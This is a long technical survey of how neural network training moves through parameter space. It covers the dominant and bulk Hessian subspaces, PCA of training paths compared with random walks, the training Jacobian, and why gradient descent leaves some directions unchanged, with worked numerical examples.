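Deng and colleagues also describe how alignment changes when SGD starts far from the minimum with a constant step size. Alignment first falls, because the weights descend quickly along the steep directions. It later rises and settles at a level that depends only on the curvatures, the noise and the step size. If the noise is equally strong in all directions and the steps are small, the share of the gradient's squared length in the dominant directions settles near the sum of the dominant curvatures divided by the sum of all curvatures.

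For example, with 50 directions of curvature 100 and 450 of curvature 1, the share is 5,000/5,450, or about 92%. The formula does not depend on the position of the minimum, so a gradient can be 92% aligned with the steep directions whichever directions training still needs to move in.

The theorems make the strong assumptions that the curvature never changes and that the dominant directions make up a fixed fraction of all directions as the number of parameters grows. The simulations used 50 dominant directions out of 500, while the digit network of Gur-Ari and colleagues has 10 out of 89,610. The analysis explains how updates along only the dominant directions can fail, but it does not predict the behaviour of a particular network.

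### What the steep part of the gradient does

The success of bulk-only updates suggests that training could drop the dominant part of each update and take bigger steps. When Zakarin and Singh trained small networks with bulk-only updates from the first step, the results were erratic, though some runs did about as well as SGD. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional network reached 54.8% test accuracy with SGD, 53.9% with the ten steepest directions removed from its updates, and 37.8% with only five removed.

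At larger learning rates, bulk-only updates often made the loss diverge. Under SGD the largest curvatures rose at first and then levelled off, but under bulk-only updates they kept growing, so a step size that was safe early in training could later be far too large. In a digit network that had already trained for 6,000 steps, switching to bulk-only updates with a larger learning rate lowered the loss faster at first and then made it unstable. Zakarin and Singh conclude that movement along the steep directions limits the curvature.

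The dominant part of the update may also help a network generalise. Song and colleagues looked only at the training loss. Zakarin and Singh scaled the dominant and bulk parts separately. Larger bulk steps gave the lowest training losses, but the highest test accuracies came from settings that gave relatively more weight to the dominant part. These runs used one small dataset, and some settings that favoured the bulk also did well on test images.

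A less drastic approach is to shrink the dominant part and enlarge the bulk part. In *BSFA*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tested the two changes separately on a transformer with 2 million parameters. Changing the size of the dominant part hardly affected training speed, but a larger dominant part caused more spikes in the loss. Tripling the bulk part made training much faster. Tripling both parts, which is the same as tripling the learning rate, made training diverge.

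They then halved the dominant part and quadrupled the bulk part. In the two-parameter valley, y would then halve in about 1,700 steps instead of 6,900, and the typical jitter in x would fall from 0.023 to 0.016. With the same settings, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a larger image classifier on CIFAR-100 needed 50 passes through the data to match the test accuracy that well-tuned SGD with momentum reached after 200.

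Computing Hessian eigenvectors during training is too slow for large models, so Zhou and colleagues estimate the dominant subspace by running PCA on a short list of recent updates. This works because updates oscillate along the steep directions and so vary most there. With this estimate, applied separately to each block of weights, language models with 72 and 134 million parameters trained about twice as fast as with AdamW.

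Training on several machines also reveals the steep directions. In local SGD, each machine trains its own copy of the network for a few steps, and the machines then average their copies. Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, trained on four machines and averaged every five steps. They first repeated the projection test on the averaged steps. Training with dominant-only steps stalled, while training with bulk-only steps closely followed normal training.

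They then showed that the copies differ most along the steep directions just before averaging, mainly because of noise. In the valley, the noise is about 100 along x and about 2 along y, so the copies spread out far more along x. With equal noise in both directions, five steps of damping would make them agree slightly better along x than along y. Studies of real networks also find that noise is stronger where the curvature is higher. A list of recent differences between copies therefore gives an estimate of the dominant subspace without any Hessian computation, and in the experiments of Dimlioglu and colleagues, longer lists captured more of it.

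### Choosing directions by the gradient instead

AliAhmad and Shukla (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, rank the Hessian's eigenvectors by how much of the gradient lies along each one, rather than by steepness. At each step they keep the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the gradient's squared length, such as 95%. They tested this on physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation.

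For the wave equation, the network had 1,981 parameters and trained on full batches. Each step used a line search, which shortens a trial step until the loss falls enough. The unrestricted network ended with a relative error of 15.8%, compared with 19.2% for the restricted network when it kept 95% of the gradient and 17.0% when it kept 99%. The selected directions came from both ends of the spectrum, the steepest and the nearly flat.

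On Poisson's equation, another standard test problem, a second-order method using a median of 10 to 16 directions per step reached errors of about one part in a million, similar to those of the unrestricted method with a line search. But the restricted runs took 1,300 to 2,580 iterations to reach a loss that the unrestricted runs with a line search reached in 50 to 70. Each configuration ran only once.

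Without a line search, the method has the same weakness as dominant-only updates. In the valley under SGD, x carries 99.8% of the gradient, so a 95% threshold selects x alone and y never moves. Similarly, when AliAhmad and Shukla used a fixed step size on the wave equation, the selected set shrank to the single steepest direction near the edge of stability, and training stalled. In a network with 921 parameters, the method kept pace with unrestricted training only at thresholds of 99.999% or higher, which selected about 400 to 700 directions during the main part of training.

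Even the successful runs are weak evidence that training is confined to a few directions, because they choose the directions again at every step. Training is confined only if the same few directions suffice for a long stretch. Each step of plain gradient descent lies along the gradient, so some small subspace always contains a single step. Ten new directions at each step could cover all 1,981 dimensions in about 200 steps.

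### How much the projection test rules out

The subspace that Gur-Ari and colleagues found changed slowly, which made it a candidate for such a lasting subspace. Song and colleagues ruled it out by showing that training cannot continue inside it, but nearly every other candidate remains possible. In the digit network with 89,610 parameters, removing the dominant subspace leaves 99.99% of the dimensions. Successful training in this bulk could move along thousands of directions or only twenty, and the projection test does not distinguish between these cases.

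The result is also consistent with successful training in random subspaces. Li and colleagues used a 750-dimensional random subspace for digits, and because the dominant subspace has only ten dimensions, at least 740 independent directions of the random one lie in the bulk at any point of training. Song and colleagues note that the subspaces other researchers found from the path of an earlier training run also differ from the dominant subspace, so those don't conflict with the result either. Determining whether ordinary training moves along only a few directions within the bulk requires a record of the weights from start to finish.

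## How many dimensions does the path of training span?

To record the path of training, researchers save snapshots of all the weights at regular intervals. Each snapshot is one point in parameter space, and PCA finds the directions along which the snapshots vary most. A few directions usually account for most of the movement, even with millions of weights. This is weaker evidence than it seems that training stays within a few dimensions, because a path made of random steps gives almost the same result.

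### PCA on a path

PCA first subtracts the average snapshot from every snapshot. The first principal component is the direction that holds the largest share of the total squared length of the resulting vectors. The second is the direction with the largest share among those at right angles to the first, and so on. Each component's share is called the variance it explains.

The two-parameter network that starts at w = 1, v = 0 follows a curve to about (1.60, 1.25). Snapshots at v = 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.25 have w = 1, 1.12, 1.41 and 1.60. Their first principal component points along (0.44, 0.90) and explains 99.3% of the variance, so the path looks almost one-dimensional although it is curved. If the network starts from the same point and moves only in this direction, it still reaches zero loss, near (1.61, 1.24).

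For a network with 78,330 parameters, the full covariance matrix would have about 6.1 billion entries. But the principal components are always combinations of the snapshots, so a matrix with one row and one column per snapshot is enough to find them. For 30 snapshots, that matrix has 900 entries. For the same reason, 30 snapshots can reveal at most 29 dimensions, even if the path between them spans more.

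### Retraining along the main directions

PCA describes a path but does not show whether the directions it finds are enough for training. Li, Tan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*. They trained each network normally for a while, saved its weights after every pass through the data, and found the first principal components of those saved weights. Then they reset the network to its starting weights and trained it again along only those components.

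The first experiment trained ResNet8, a small image classifier with 78,330 parameters, on CIFAR-10. The first five principal components of its path over 30 passes through the training data explained over 90% of the path's variance. Retraining along 15 components gave 85.2% test accuracy, compared with 83.8% for ordinary training. The method of Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, which trains along random directions, gave 58.4% with 7,982 directions, and a variant that redraws the directions at every step gave 70.3%.

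Next came eleven larger networks on CIFAR-100, always with 40 directions. The table shows the test accuracy of five of them.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary, 100 passes | Ordinary, 200 passes | 40 directions from 50 passes | 40 directions from 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 0.78 million | 58.6% | 70.3% | 69.9% | 70.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 6.2 million | 66.3% | 76.9% | 75.7% | 77.3% |
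| DenseNet121 | 7.0 million | 64.6% | 76.8% | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| Xception | 21.0 million | 65.8% | 75.5% | 75.7% | 75.6% |
| VGG11 | 28.5 million | 59.9% | 68.9% | 68.7% | 70.2% |

Retraining along directions from 100 passes beat 200 passes of ordinary training in eight of the eleven networks and came within half a percentage point in the other three. A ResNet-18 retrained on ImageNet along 120 directions reached 69.7% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for ordinary training.

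The number 40 is a choice, not a measurement of how many directions each network needs. Since 50 snapshots span at most 49 dimensions, the 40 directions capture nearly all the variation among them. The paper's theoretical argument applies only to extremely wide networks whose weights barely move, so only the experiments support the claim about ordinary networks.

Restricting training to 30 directions limited what the networks could memorise. Li, Tan and colleagues gave random labels to 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Ordinary training peaked at 49.3% test accuracy and ended at 24.8%, while the restricted training ended at 51.0%.

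### Why this does not make training cheap

Finding the directions requires ordinary training in the full parameter space. The fastest version then retrains with a second-order method (one that also estimates curvature), which is practical because the curvature matrix for 40 directions has only 1,600 entries. The whole procedure took about 30% less time than ordinary training, but over 80% of the procedure's time was spent on the ordinary training that produced the snapshots.

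Each retraining step also still computes the gradient for every weight and then projects it onto the subspace. For VGG11, the 40 directions contain about 1.14 billion numbers, 40 times as many as the network has weights.

The directions can be combined into a better network than any of the snapshots they came from. The snapshots were taken during the first 50 or 100 passes, when the networks were about 9 to 15 points less accurate than at the end of ordinary training, yet some combination of them was about as good as the final network. Ordinary training kept its learning rate high until pass 150, so the snapshots probably jittered around a better point, much as x jitters around the floor of the two-parameter valley, and combining them can cancel that jitter.

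Li, Huang and colleagues (2022) explain the link to averaging in *Trainable Weight Averaging*, a later paper from the same group. Every network that the retraining can reach is a weighted sum of the starting weights and the snapshots, so retraining amounts to tuning the coefficients of that sum. A plain average of snapshots, which many people already used to improve trained networks, is one point in the same space. They describe the 2021 method of extracting directions as inefficient and numerically unstable, and instead use the snapshots themselves, centred and rescaled, as the directions. Tuning the average in this way took 30 to 50% fewer passes and gave similar or better accuracy.

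This is evidence that a network can be trained with fewer degrees of freedom once unrestricted training has identified the right ones, as in the lottery subspaces of Larsen and colleagues. Whether the original path was itself confined to a few dimensions is a separate question, and the evidence for that is how much of the path's variance a few principal components explain.

### A random walk passes the same test

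A random walk takes every step in a random direction. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, 1,000 such steps are nearly at right angles to one another, so the walk spans 1,000 dimensions with no preference for any of them. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that PCA still makes it look low-dimensional. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, component k explains a share of the variance equal to

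6 / (π²k²)

The first component therefore explains 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%. Twelve components explain 95%, and 66 explain 99%.

This happens because each position is the sum of all the steps so far. Neighbouring positions share most of their steps, and the largest differences are between early and late positions, so a few slow changes account for most of the variation. Over time, the walk's position along component k follows a cosine with k half-waves, whatever the individual steps were.

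By this standard, the variance figure for ResNet8 shows very little about how many dimensions the training path spans. Li, Tan and colleagues reported over 90% of the variance in the first five components, and a random walk with 30 snapshots has 89%.

Plots of the path can mislead in the same way. The first two principal components of a random walk trace a smooth arc with a turning point, which could be mistaken for a change of phase in learning. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies PCA to the outputs of small transformers during training. It warns about this problem and treats such a trend as meaningful only because separate measurements of the loss agree with it.

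To compare real training with a random walk, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. Its 25 million parameters were too many for PCA, so they first projected the weights onto 30,000 random dimensions. The variance explained by each component generally matched that of a random walk, except that the first component's was much larger, especially near the end of training. A random walk with a steady drift produces this pattern, because the drift appears in the first component and leaves the others unchanged. The first component is therefore the best evidence of consistent movement, while the rapid decline in variance across the others could come from noise.

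They also analysed random walks in a bowl, where the slope pulls the walk back towards the bottom. The pull takes over after about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, where α is the fraction of the distance to the bottom that each step removes. In the two-parameter valley, that is about 5 steps along the steep x direction and about 5,000 along y. The largest components of a long path therefore lie along the flattest directions. This fits the evidence that training makes its lasting progress outside the dominant subspace, but it also means that noise alone can produce large components in flat directions.

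### Few path components, full-rank weights

The smallest counts come from networks that learn arithmetic. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2026) trained transformers to simultaneously add two numbers, multiply them, and add their squares, giving only the remainder after division by 97. For example, 60 + 50 is 110, so the answer is 13. Such networks often memorise the training examples and only much later begin to answer unseen ones correctly, which researchers call grokking.

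Xu trained models of three sizes (about 315,000, 580,000 and 2.2 million parameters) with five strengths of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, giving 15 conditions. For each, Xu found the principal components of the training path, kept the first few, and rebuilt the final model using only the part of the total weight change that lay along them. In every condition, 2 to 6 components were enough for all three tasks to reach 95% of the trained model's accuracy. Reaching 99% took 3 to 16 components in 13 conditions and more than 30 in the other two, both of which used the largest model. The task with squares caused most of this difference, because its last few points of accuracy depended on many small components.

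Explained variance was a poor guide to accuracy even here. The first component explained 90 to 97% of the variance, but the first two together gave only about 40 to 60% accuracy.

Xu then tried to compress the same models one matrix at a time, keeping only the 64 strongest directions of the change that training had made to each weight matrix. The table compares the two methods at the highest weight decay. A random guess would score about 1%.

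| Parameters | 64 directions per matrix | 5 path components | Full trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 315,427 | 3.5% | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| 580,387 | 3.3% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| 2,209,059 | 8.2% | 99.4% | 98.9% |

At the lowest weight decay, keeping 64 directions worked better, with scores of 67 to 87%. Keeping 50 directions per matrix typically preserved about 88% of the energy of the change but left accuracy near chance.

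Xu describes the solutions as low-rank globally and full-rank locally, and proposes that the networks store what they learn in patterns that span all their matrices. The solutions can be both because the global method counts the dimensions that the training path spans, while the local method counts the rank of the change to each matrix. If training added a growing multiple of the identity matrix to a 128 × 128 matrix, the path would be a straight line, which spans one dimension, but the change would have rank 128.

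Rebuilding the model from its path is also an easy test to pass, because the components come from a path that leads to the final model. As with the lottery subspaces, one direction is always enough if it is chosen using the final weights. Xu suggests that the starting weights and a few components would describe a model compactly, but each component has as many entries as the model has weights. For the largest model, five components contain 11 million numbers, five times as many as the model itself. The output layers also kept their final trained values in all these tests.

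Random motion again gives a high baseline. Xu subtracted the starting weights, rather than the average weights, from each snapshot, which raises the first component's share of the variance. For a long random walk treated this way, the first component explains 81% of the variance and the first three explain 93%, compared with 90 to 97% and more than 96% for the grokking paths. The first five components of such a walk also contain 96% of the squared distance between its start and end. Five components can therefore recover most of the final change even if learning did not follow a few directions.

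### Controls that separate learning from chance

The path of training needs to be compared with a random walk of the same length and step sizes. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) made this comparison for transformers with about 290,000 parameters that learned one arithmetic task each. In PCA on the path of each attention matrix, the first component held 68 to 83% of the variance, which was 5 to 20 standard deviations above the random walk's share. A random walk's share hardly varies from run to run in so many dimensions, so a gap of a few percentage points can amount to many standard deviations. The difference is therefore too large to be chance, but much smaller than 68 to 83% suggests on its own.

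*Progressive Cramming* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, but for a different kind of path, the one an optimiser takes when it compresses a passage of text into a few learned tokens. The baseline is a random walk whose steps have the same lengths as the real ones, but in shuffled order and random directions. In smaller models, the real paths had 82 to 89% as many dimensions as this random walk, so the walk shared most of their apparent simplicity. Computing this baseline for network weights would need only the saved steps.

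Accuracy is another control. Fifteen directions from a random walk would train ResNet8 no better than any other 15 random directions, which are far too few. The components that Li, Tan and colleagues used must therefore contain information about the task, even though their explained variance does not show it.

Retraining can also fail. In the smaller grokking models, Xu projected the gradient onto 16 path directions from step 500 onwards, after the networks had memorised the training examples, and none of 12 runs learned to generalise. Projecting onto 16 random directions failed as well. The 16 path directions involved only attention weights, so the embeddings, feed-forward layers and output layer received no gradient, and this alone could explain the failure. When Xu removed only three quarters of the gradient outside the path directions, the networks generalised 600 to 800 steps later.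 Doing the same with random directions delayed generalisation by less than 50 steps.

The most demanding control combines runs from different random starts. Independent random walks go in different directions, so each additional run adds new dimensions, whereas runs that follow a common subspace would not. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) made this check on weights in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. The runs did not share a low-dimensional subspace, and the variance explained by the top few components fell in proportion to the number of random starts. The few directions that PCA finds in one run are therefore specific to that run. This may be partly because reordering a network's neurons, which leaves its function unchanged, can make its new weights perpendicular to the old ones.

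### One path in the space of predictions

Mao and colleagues found a common path when they compared the networks' predictions instead of their weights. A classifier gives each class a probability for every training image, and they treated the full list of a network's probabilities as one point. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so these points lie in a space of 450,000 dimensions, nine per image because the ten probabilities add up to 1. Networks of any size or design can be represented in this space, and swapping a network's neurons does not move its point.

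They measured how far apart two networks p and q are with the Bhattacharyya distance, averaged over N images:

−(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pₙ(c) · qₙ(c))

Here pₙ(c) is the probability that network p gives to class c for image n. For one image and two classes, the distance between a pure guess, (0.5, 0.5), and the correct answer, (1, 0), is −log √0.5 ≈ 0.35. This is half the usual classification loss, here 0.69. Mao and colleagues then used a relative of PCA that places networks in a few dimensions while preserving these distances as well as possible. Explained stress, which is similar to explained variance, measures how well the method preserves them.

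In one study, researchers trained 2,296 network configurations on CIFAR-10. These included fully connected, convolutional, residual and transformer networks with 0.3 to 43.9 million parameters, trained with three optimisers, various learning rates and batch sizes, and ten random starts. Recording each about 70 times during training gave 151,407 models. Three dimensions explained 76% of the stress, and 50 explained 98%. On CIFAR-10 test images, the figures were 63% and 95%. For 792 models trained on ImageNet, they were 84% and 96%.

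Architecture affected the path most. Fully connected networks and transformers followed different paths from convolutional networks, and the differences were clearer on the test images. Optimiser and batch size had the next largest effect, while weight decay, image augmentation and random initialisation had little. Even networks first trained on random labels soon joined the common path when trained on the real ones.

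A residual network with 43.9 million parameters followed almost the same path as one with 0.3 million, but got further along it in the same number of updates. This is some of the best evidence that a large network learns like a smaller one. The two still ended as different functions, with median test errors of 9.6% for the large network and 17.6% for the small one. Mao and colleagues suggest that better training might allow small networks to match large ones, though their experiments did not test this.

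Part of the common structure comes from the endpoints of training. With ordinary starting weights, every network assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes, and successful training ends near the correct labels. Mao and colleagues reproduced much of the three-dimensional picture from four points: equal probabilities for all classes, the correct answers, and two averages of networks early and late in training. They propose that networks of all kinds learn the same easy images first and the same hard ones last.

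### Data, initial weights and training time

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical account of this structure for linear models, which are simple enough to analyse exactly and whose predictions are weighted sums of the inputs. Their paper, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, was published in *Physical Review E* in January 2026. A model or dataset is "sloppy" if a few directions matter a great deal and the importance of the rest falls off geometrically.

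A linear model has a bowl-shaped loss, so each gradient step of size η multiplies the error along direction i by 1 − ηλᵢ, where λᵢ is the strength of that direction in the correlation matrix of the inputs. For example, let the first strength be 1, each later strength be 0.37 times the one before, and η be 0.5. After 100 steps, the error along the first three directions is almost zero, but the error along the tenth has shrunk by only 0.6%. The predictions have moved almost entirely along a few directions, even if the model could fit any labels. The correlation strengths of images, text and sound all fall steeply in a similar way.

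The number of dimensions that many such paths span depends on three quantities, which Mao and colleagues varied together:

- how steeply the strengths of the data's directions fall
- how large the weights of the correct solution are compared with the random initial weights
- how many steps the training takes

When the correct weights were more than about nine times as large as the initial ones, fewer than three dimensions held 95% of the variance over a wide range of data and training times. Large initial weights scatter the starting points, so the paths span more dimensions. Longer training increases the effect of this scatter. With large initial weights and data whose directions are almost equally strong, the paths were high-dimensional at every training time.

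The analysis extends to SGD, weight decay and kernel machines, which are linear models on fixed features. Its link to deep networks is empirical. On CIFAR-10, coordinates built only from linear networks represented the paths of deep networks nearly as well as coordinates built from all the networks together.

The weights of a linear model move only along combinations of its training inputs, so the data also limit its path in parameter space. In a deep network, the relation between weights and predictions changes as the weights move, so a path that spans few dimensions in prediction space can span many in weight space, or the reverse.

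## Why would training leave most directions unchanged?

Plain gradient descent changes each layer's weights only along combinations of that layer's inputs, as it does in a linear model. For deeper layers, these inputs are the outputs of the layer below. If the inputs never have a component along some direction, the weights in that direction keep their random starting values throughout training.

### Errors times inputs

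For one training example, the gradient of a layer's weight matrix is an outer product:

G = δxᵀ

For a single example, the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's weight matrix has the entry δᵢxⱼ for neuron i and input j, where xⱼ is the layer's jth input and δᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to neuron i's weighted sum. Every row is a multiple of the input vector x, so the matrix has rank at most 1. The gradient for a batch of B examples is the sum of B such matrices, so its rank is at most B.

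Suppose a layer has three inputs and two neurons, and the batch holds two examples. One has inputs (1, 1, 0) and error signals (1, 2), and the other has inputs (0, 1, 1) and error signals (3, −1). Neuron 1's gradient is 1 × (1, 1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (1, 4, 3), and neuron 2's is (2, 1, −1). Both inputs are perpendicular to (1, −1, 1), so both gradients are too. If neuron 1 starts at (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), a step of size 0.1 takes it to (0.4, −0.2, −0.2), and its dot product with (1, −1, 1) stays at 0.4. Training on this batch therefore changes all six weights but leaves two of the layer's six dimensions unchanged, one for each neuron.

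Batch size limits the rank of each gradient, but this does little to keep directions unchanged over a whole run. In a 1,000 × 1,000 layer, a batch of 32 gives a gradient of rank at most 32, but 32 such steps can add up to full rank. Over the run, only directions missing from every input are guaranteed to stay unchanged. In a convolutional layer, each image contributes one outer product per filter position, so a single image can give a gradient of high rank.

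The exact argument fails under Adam. Adam's first step changes all three weights of neuron 1 by −0.1, even though their gradients differ, and the component along (1, −1, 1) falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Under Adam, a weight is guaranteed to stay unchanged only if its own gradient is always zero. Weight decay also shrinks weights that never affect the network's output on the data.

### Blank pixels

Some pixels in MNIST are blank in every image, so the weights on those inputs get no gradient. According to the dataset's description on OpenML, its makers scaled each digit to fit a 20 × 20 box and then centred it in a 28 × 28 image by its centre of mass. The margin around a central 20 × 20 box has 384 pixels, but lopsided digits extend into it, so fewer than 384 are always blank. In *Warning message while training the Model*, Cook (2018) told a forum user, whose software had warned about constant pixels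 in a set of 42,000 digits, that the corner pixels are always blank.

If the first layer has 128 neurons, each pixel that is always blank leaves 128 weights at their starting values, so the four corner pixels account for 512. The whole margin would account for at most 49,152 weights, or 49% of the layer, if it were always blank. *Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning* (2024) shows that the weights from the corners are the smallest on average in a trained MNIST network with 118,282 parameters, as we would expect if training enlarged the other weights and left these near their small random starting values.

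Preprocessing can slightly reduce the number of unchanged directions. Many people subtract the average brightness from every pixel, which gives all the blank pixels the same nonzero value. Each neuron's weights on these pixels then receive the same gradient and change by the same amount, so only the differences between them stay fixed. With n blank pixels, each neuron has n − 1 unchanged directions instead of n.

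### Differentiating the end of training by its start

In *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) looked for unchanged directions without assuming where they come from. They treated a whole training run as a function from starting weights to final weights and computed its Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in each final weight per small change in each starting weight.

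The two-parameter network that starts at w = 1, v = 0 ends near (1.60, 1.25). If it starts at w = 1.1 instead, it ends near (1.64, 1.22), so a difference of 0.1 at the start shrinks to about 0.05 at the end. A small change in the starting v has almost no effect. If the network also has a third weight, on an input that is always zero, any change to that weight's starting value is still there at the end. The training Jacobian of this three-weight network has singular values of about 0.49, 0 and 1.

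For a bowl-shaped loss ½θᵀHθ, where H is the Hessian, the Jacobian has a simple formula. After t/η gradient steps of size η, the distance from the bottom along a direction with curvature λ has changed by a factor of (1 − ηλ)^(t/η), which approaches e^(−λt) as the steps get smaller. For all directions together,

θ(t) = exp(−Ht) θ₀

so the training Jacobian is exp(−Ht). At t = 1, a curvature of 5 gives a singular value of 0.007, a curvature of 0 gives exactly 1, and a curvature of −1, where the loss bends downwards, gives 2.7. Belrose and Scherlis propose the rank of the Jacobian minus the identity matrix as a measure of how many dimensions training uses. In the bowl this equals the rank of H.

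Whether a direction counts as unchanged depends on how close to 1 we require the value to be and on how long training runs. A curvature of 0.001 gives 0.999 at t = 1, which looks unchanged, but 0.37 at t = 1,000.

Their main network had 64 inputs, one hidden layer of 64 neurons and ten outputs, 4,810 parameters in all. They trained it with SGD and momentum for 25 passes through a set of small digit images, until the training loss was almost zero. About 3,000 singular values were extremely close to 1. About 500 were larger, so training magnified small differences in the starting weights along those directions, and about 750 were smaller. The counts don't add up to 4,810 because the borders between these groups are gradual.

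Belrose and Scherlis call the span of the 3,000 directions the bulk, but "unchanged subspace" is a safer name because the Hessian's bulk subspace is different. They shifted the starting weights by amounts from 0.001 to 1,000 along one typical direction in the unchanged subspace, and training preserved each shift almost exactly. Along the most magnified direction, the linear approximation broke down at a shift somewhere between 0.1 and 1.

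A singular value of 1 can occur even when training moves the weights. If the loss had a constant slope along a direction, training would move the weights the same distance from any starting point, which would also give a value of 1. Belrose and Scherlis therefore measured the movement as well, and found that the weights moved little along the unchanged subspace compared with the other directions.

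### What the unchanged directions do

Shifting the final weights along an unchanged direction had almost no effect on predictions for test images. On images of white noise, where every pixel is random, it changed predictions about as much as a shift along any other direction. On test images with inverted colours, the difference between the two kinds of shift also mostly disappeared. A simple explanation is that inverting an image makes its blank corners bright, so the random weights attached to those pixels start to affect every neuron.

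Belrose and Scherlis also measured how strongly each direction affects a network's outputs before training. About 600 directions had almost no influence when the inputs were test digits, compared with only 65 when the inputs were white noise. These 65 result from the network's arithmetic and don't depend on the data. Adding the same number to all ten outgoing weights of a hidden neuron changes all ten class scores by the same amount, so the class probabilities don't change. Each of the 64 hidden neurons has one such direction, and the output biases have one more.

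The 600 directions overlapped strongly with the unchanged subspace but make up only a fifth of it. Most of the unchanged directions must therefore have influenced the outputs at the start, but presumably too weakly for 25 passes of training to change the parameters along them. Inputs that never occur are the extreme case of rare inputs, which have little effect.

The unchanged subspaces from two different random starts overlapped much more than chance would explain. Chance overlap is already large at this size, since a vector from one random 3,000-dimensional subspace of a 4,810-dimensional space has on average 62% of its squared length in another. Shuffling the training labels also changed the subspace little, whereas training on white noise left very few singular values near 1.

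The outer product explains all of this. The inputs x are the same for every random start, the labels enter only through δ, and noise contains every input direction. The order of the neurons does not matter here because an input direction that never occurs is missing for every neuron. Differences in that order may, however, be part of the reason why training paths from different random starts share no subspace.

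Belrose and Scherlis then restricted training to parts of parameter space, as Li and colleagues had done with random directions. The network could be trained along about 300 of the directions with the smallest singular values, or about 1,000 of those with the largest, but it needed about 4,000 of those with values closest to 1. Only about 3,000 values are near 1, so a set of 4,000 must include about 1,000 directions from outside the unchanged subspace, and those probably made training succeed.

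The figure of 300 is less surprising given that Li and colleagues needed only 750 random directions for a much larger digit network. These results also don't show that training is confined to few directions, since roughly 1,800 of the 4,810 directions (38%) lie outside the unchanged subspace.

Scale is the main limit of the method. Belrose and Scherlis repeated part of it on LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 61,706 parameters, trained on MNIST with Adam for three passes. Most singular values were again very close to 1, so the effect can occur with Adam, at least in a short run. The Jacobian had 3.8 billion entries, and computing the singular values alone took hundreds of days of processor time. They did not obtain the directions, so the tests on predictions and restricted training exist only for the smaller network. For ResNet-50, with 24 million weights, the Jacobian would take up about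 2.3 petabytes.

### Linear networks

The error signal δ can limit the gradient's rank as much as the inputs do. In a linear network with two hidden neurons and one output, with outgoing weights 1 and 2, δ is a multiple of (1, 2) for every example, because the error reaches the hidden neurons only through those two weights. The first layer's gradient therefore has rank at most 1, however large the batch. With K outputs, its rank is at most K.

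This holds at a single moment, and the outgoing weights change during training. Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* that the restriction still lasts for the whole run in deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row. The theorem assumes that the matrices are d × d (the last may differ), that each starts as a small number ε times an orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects, and that the data are whitened, so that the inputs vary equally in all directions.

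Let r be the rank of the correlation matrix between inputs and targets. Each weight matrix then learns only inside a fixed block of size 2r × 2r. On the remaining d − 2r directions it goes on acting exactly as it did at the start, apart from a common strength ρ that begins at ε and follows

ρ(t) = ρ(t−1) · (1 − ηλ − η ρ(t−1)^(2(L−1)))

where η is the step size, λ the weight decay and L the number of layers. With three layers, ρ = 0.1, a step size of 0.1 and no weight decay, each step lowers ρ by 0.001%, or 1% in 1,000 steps. With a weight decay of 0.01, ρ falls to about 37% of its starting value in 1,000 steps and eventually to zero, which leaves a matrix of rank at most 2r.

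The factor of 2 comes from the two sides of the gradient. Training leaves a direction v unchanged if the first gradient G sends v to zero and the starting weights map v to an output perpendicular to everything G produces. Each condition rules out up to r directions. When the starting weights are small, the same pairs of directions are also unchanged in the next layer, so the argument applies to each later layer in turn.

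In a follow-up, *Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation*, Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this to replace a three-layer linear network of width 1,000 that was learning a rank-5 matrix. The replacement trains 300 parameters instead of 3 million. With a starting scale of 0.001, they show that the squared difference between the two networks' outputs is at most about 10⁻¹⁵ at every step.

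However, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 5 takes 9,975 numbers to specify, so 300 numbers alone can't specify the solution. The rest of the information is in two fixed 1,000 × 10 matrices computed from the full network's first gradient, which already contains the target. These matrices serve the same purpose as the dictionaries of Denil and colleagues.

Directions stay unchanged for different reasons in the theorem and the Jacobian experiment. In the theorem, whitening makes every input direction equally strong, so directions stay unchanged only because the targets are simple. In the digit network, the unchanged subspace came from the inputs and hardly depended on the labels.

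### Smooth nonlinearities and ReLU

Backpropagation multiplies each neuron's error signal by the slope of the nonlinearity at that neuron's input. ReLU's slope is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. If two neurons have outgoing weights 1 and 2, an example that activates both gives a δ along (1, 2), and one that activates only the first gives a δ along (1, 0). Two such examples can give a gradient of rank 2.

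GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, has a slope of 0.5 at zero. If the starting weights are tiny, every neuron's input is near zero, so all the slopes are close to 0.5 and δ stays close to a multiple of (1, 2). Shrinking the weights does not have this effect with ReLU, because its slope depends only on the sign of the input.

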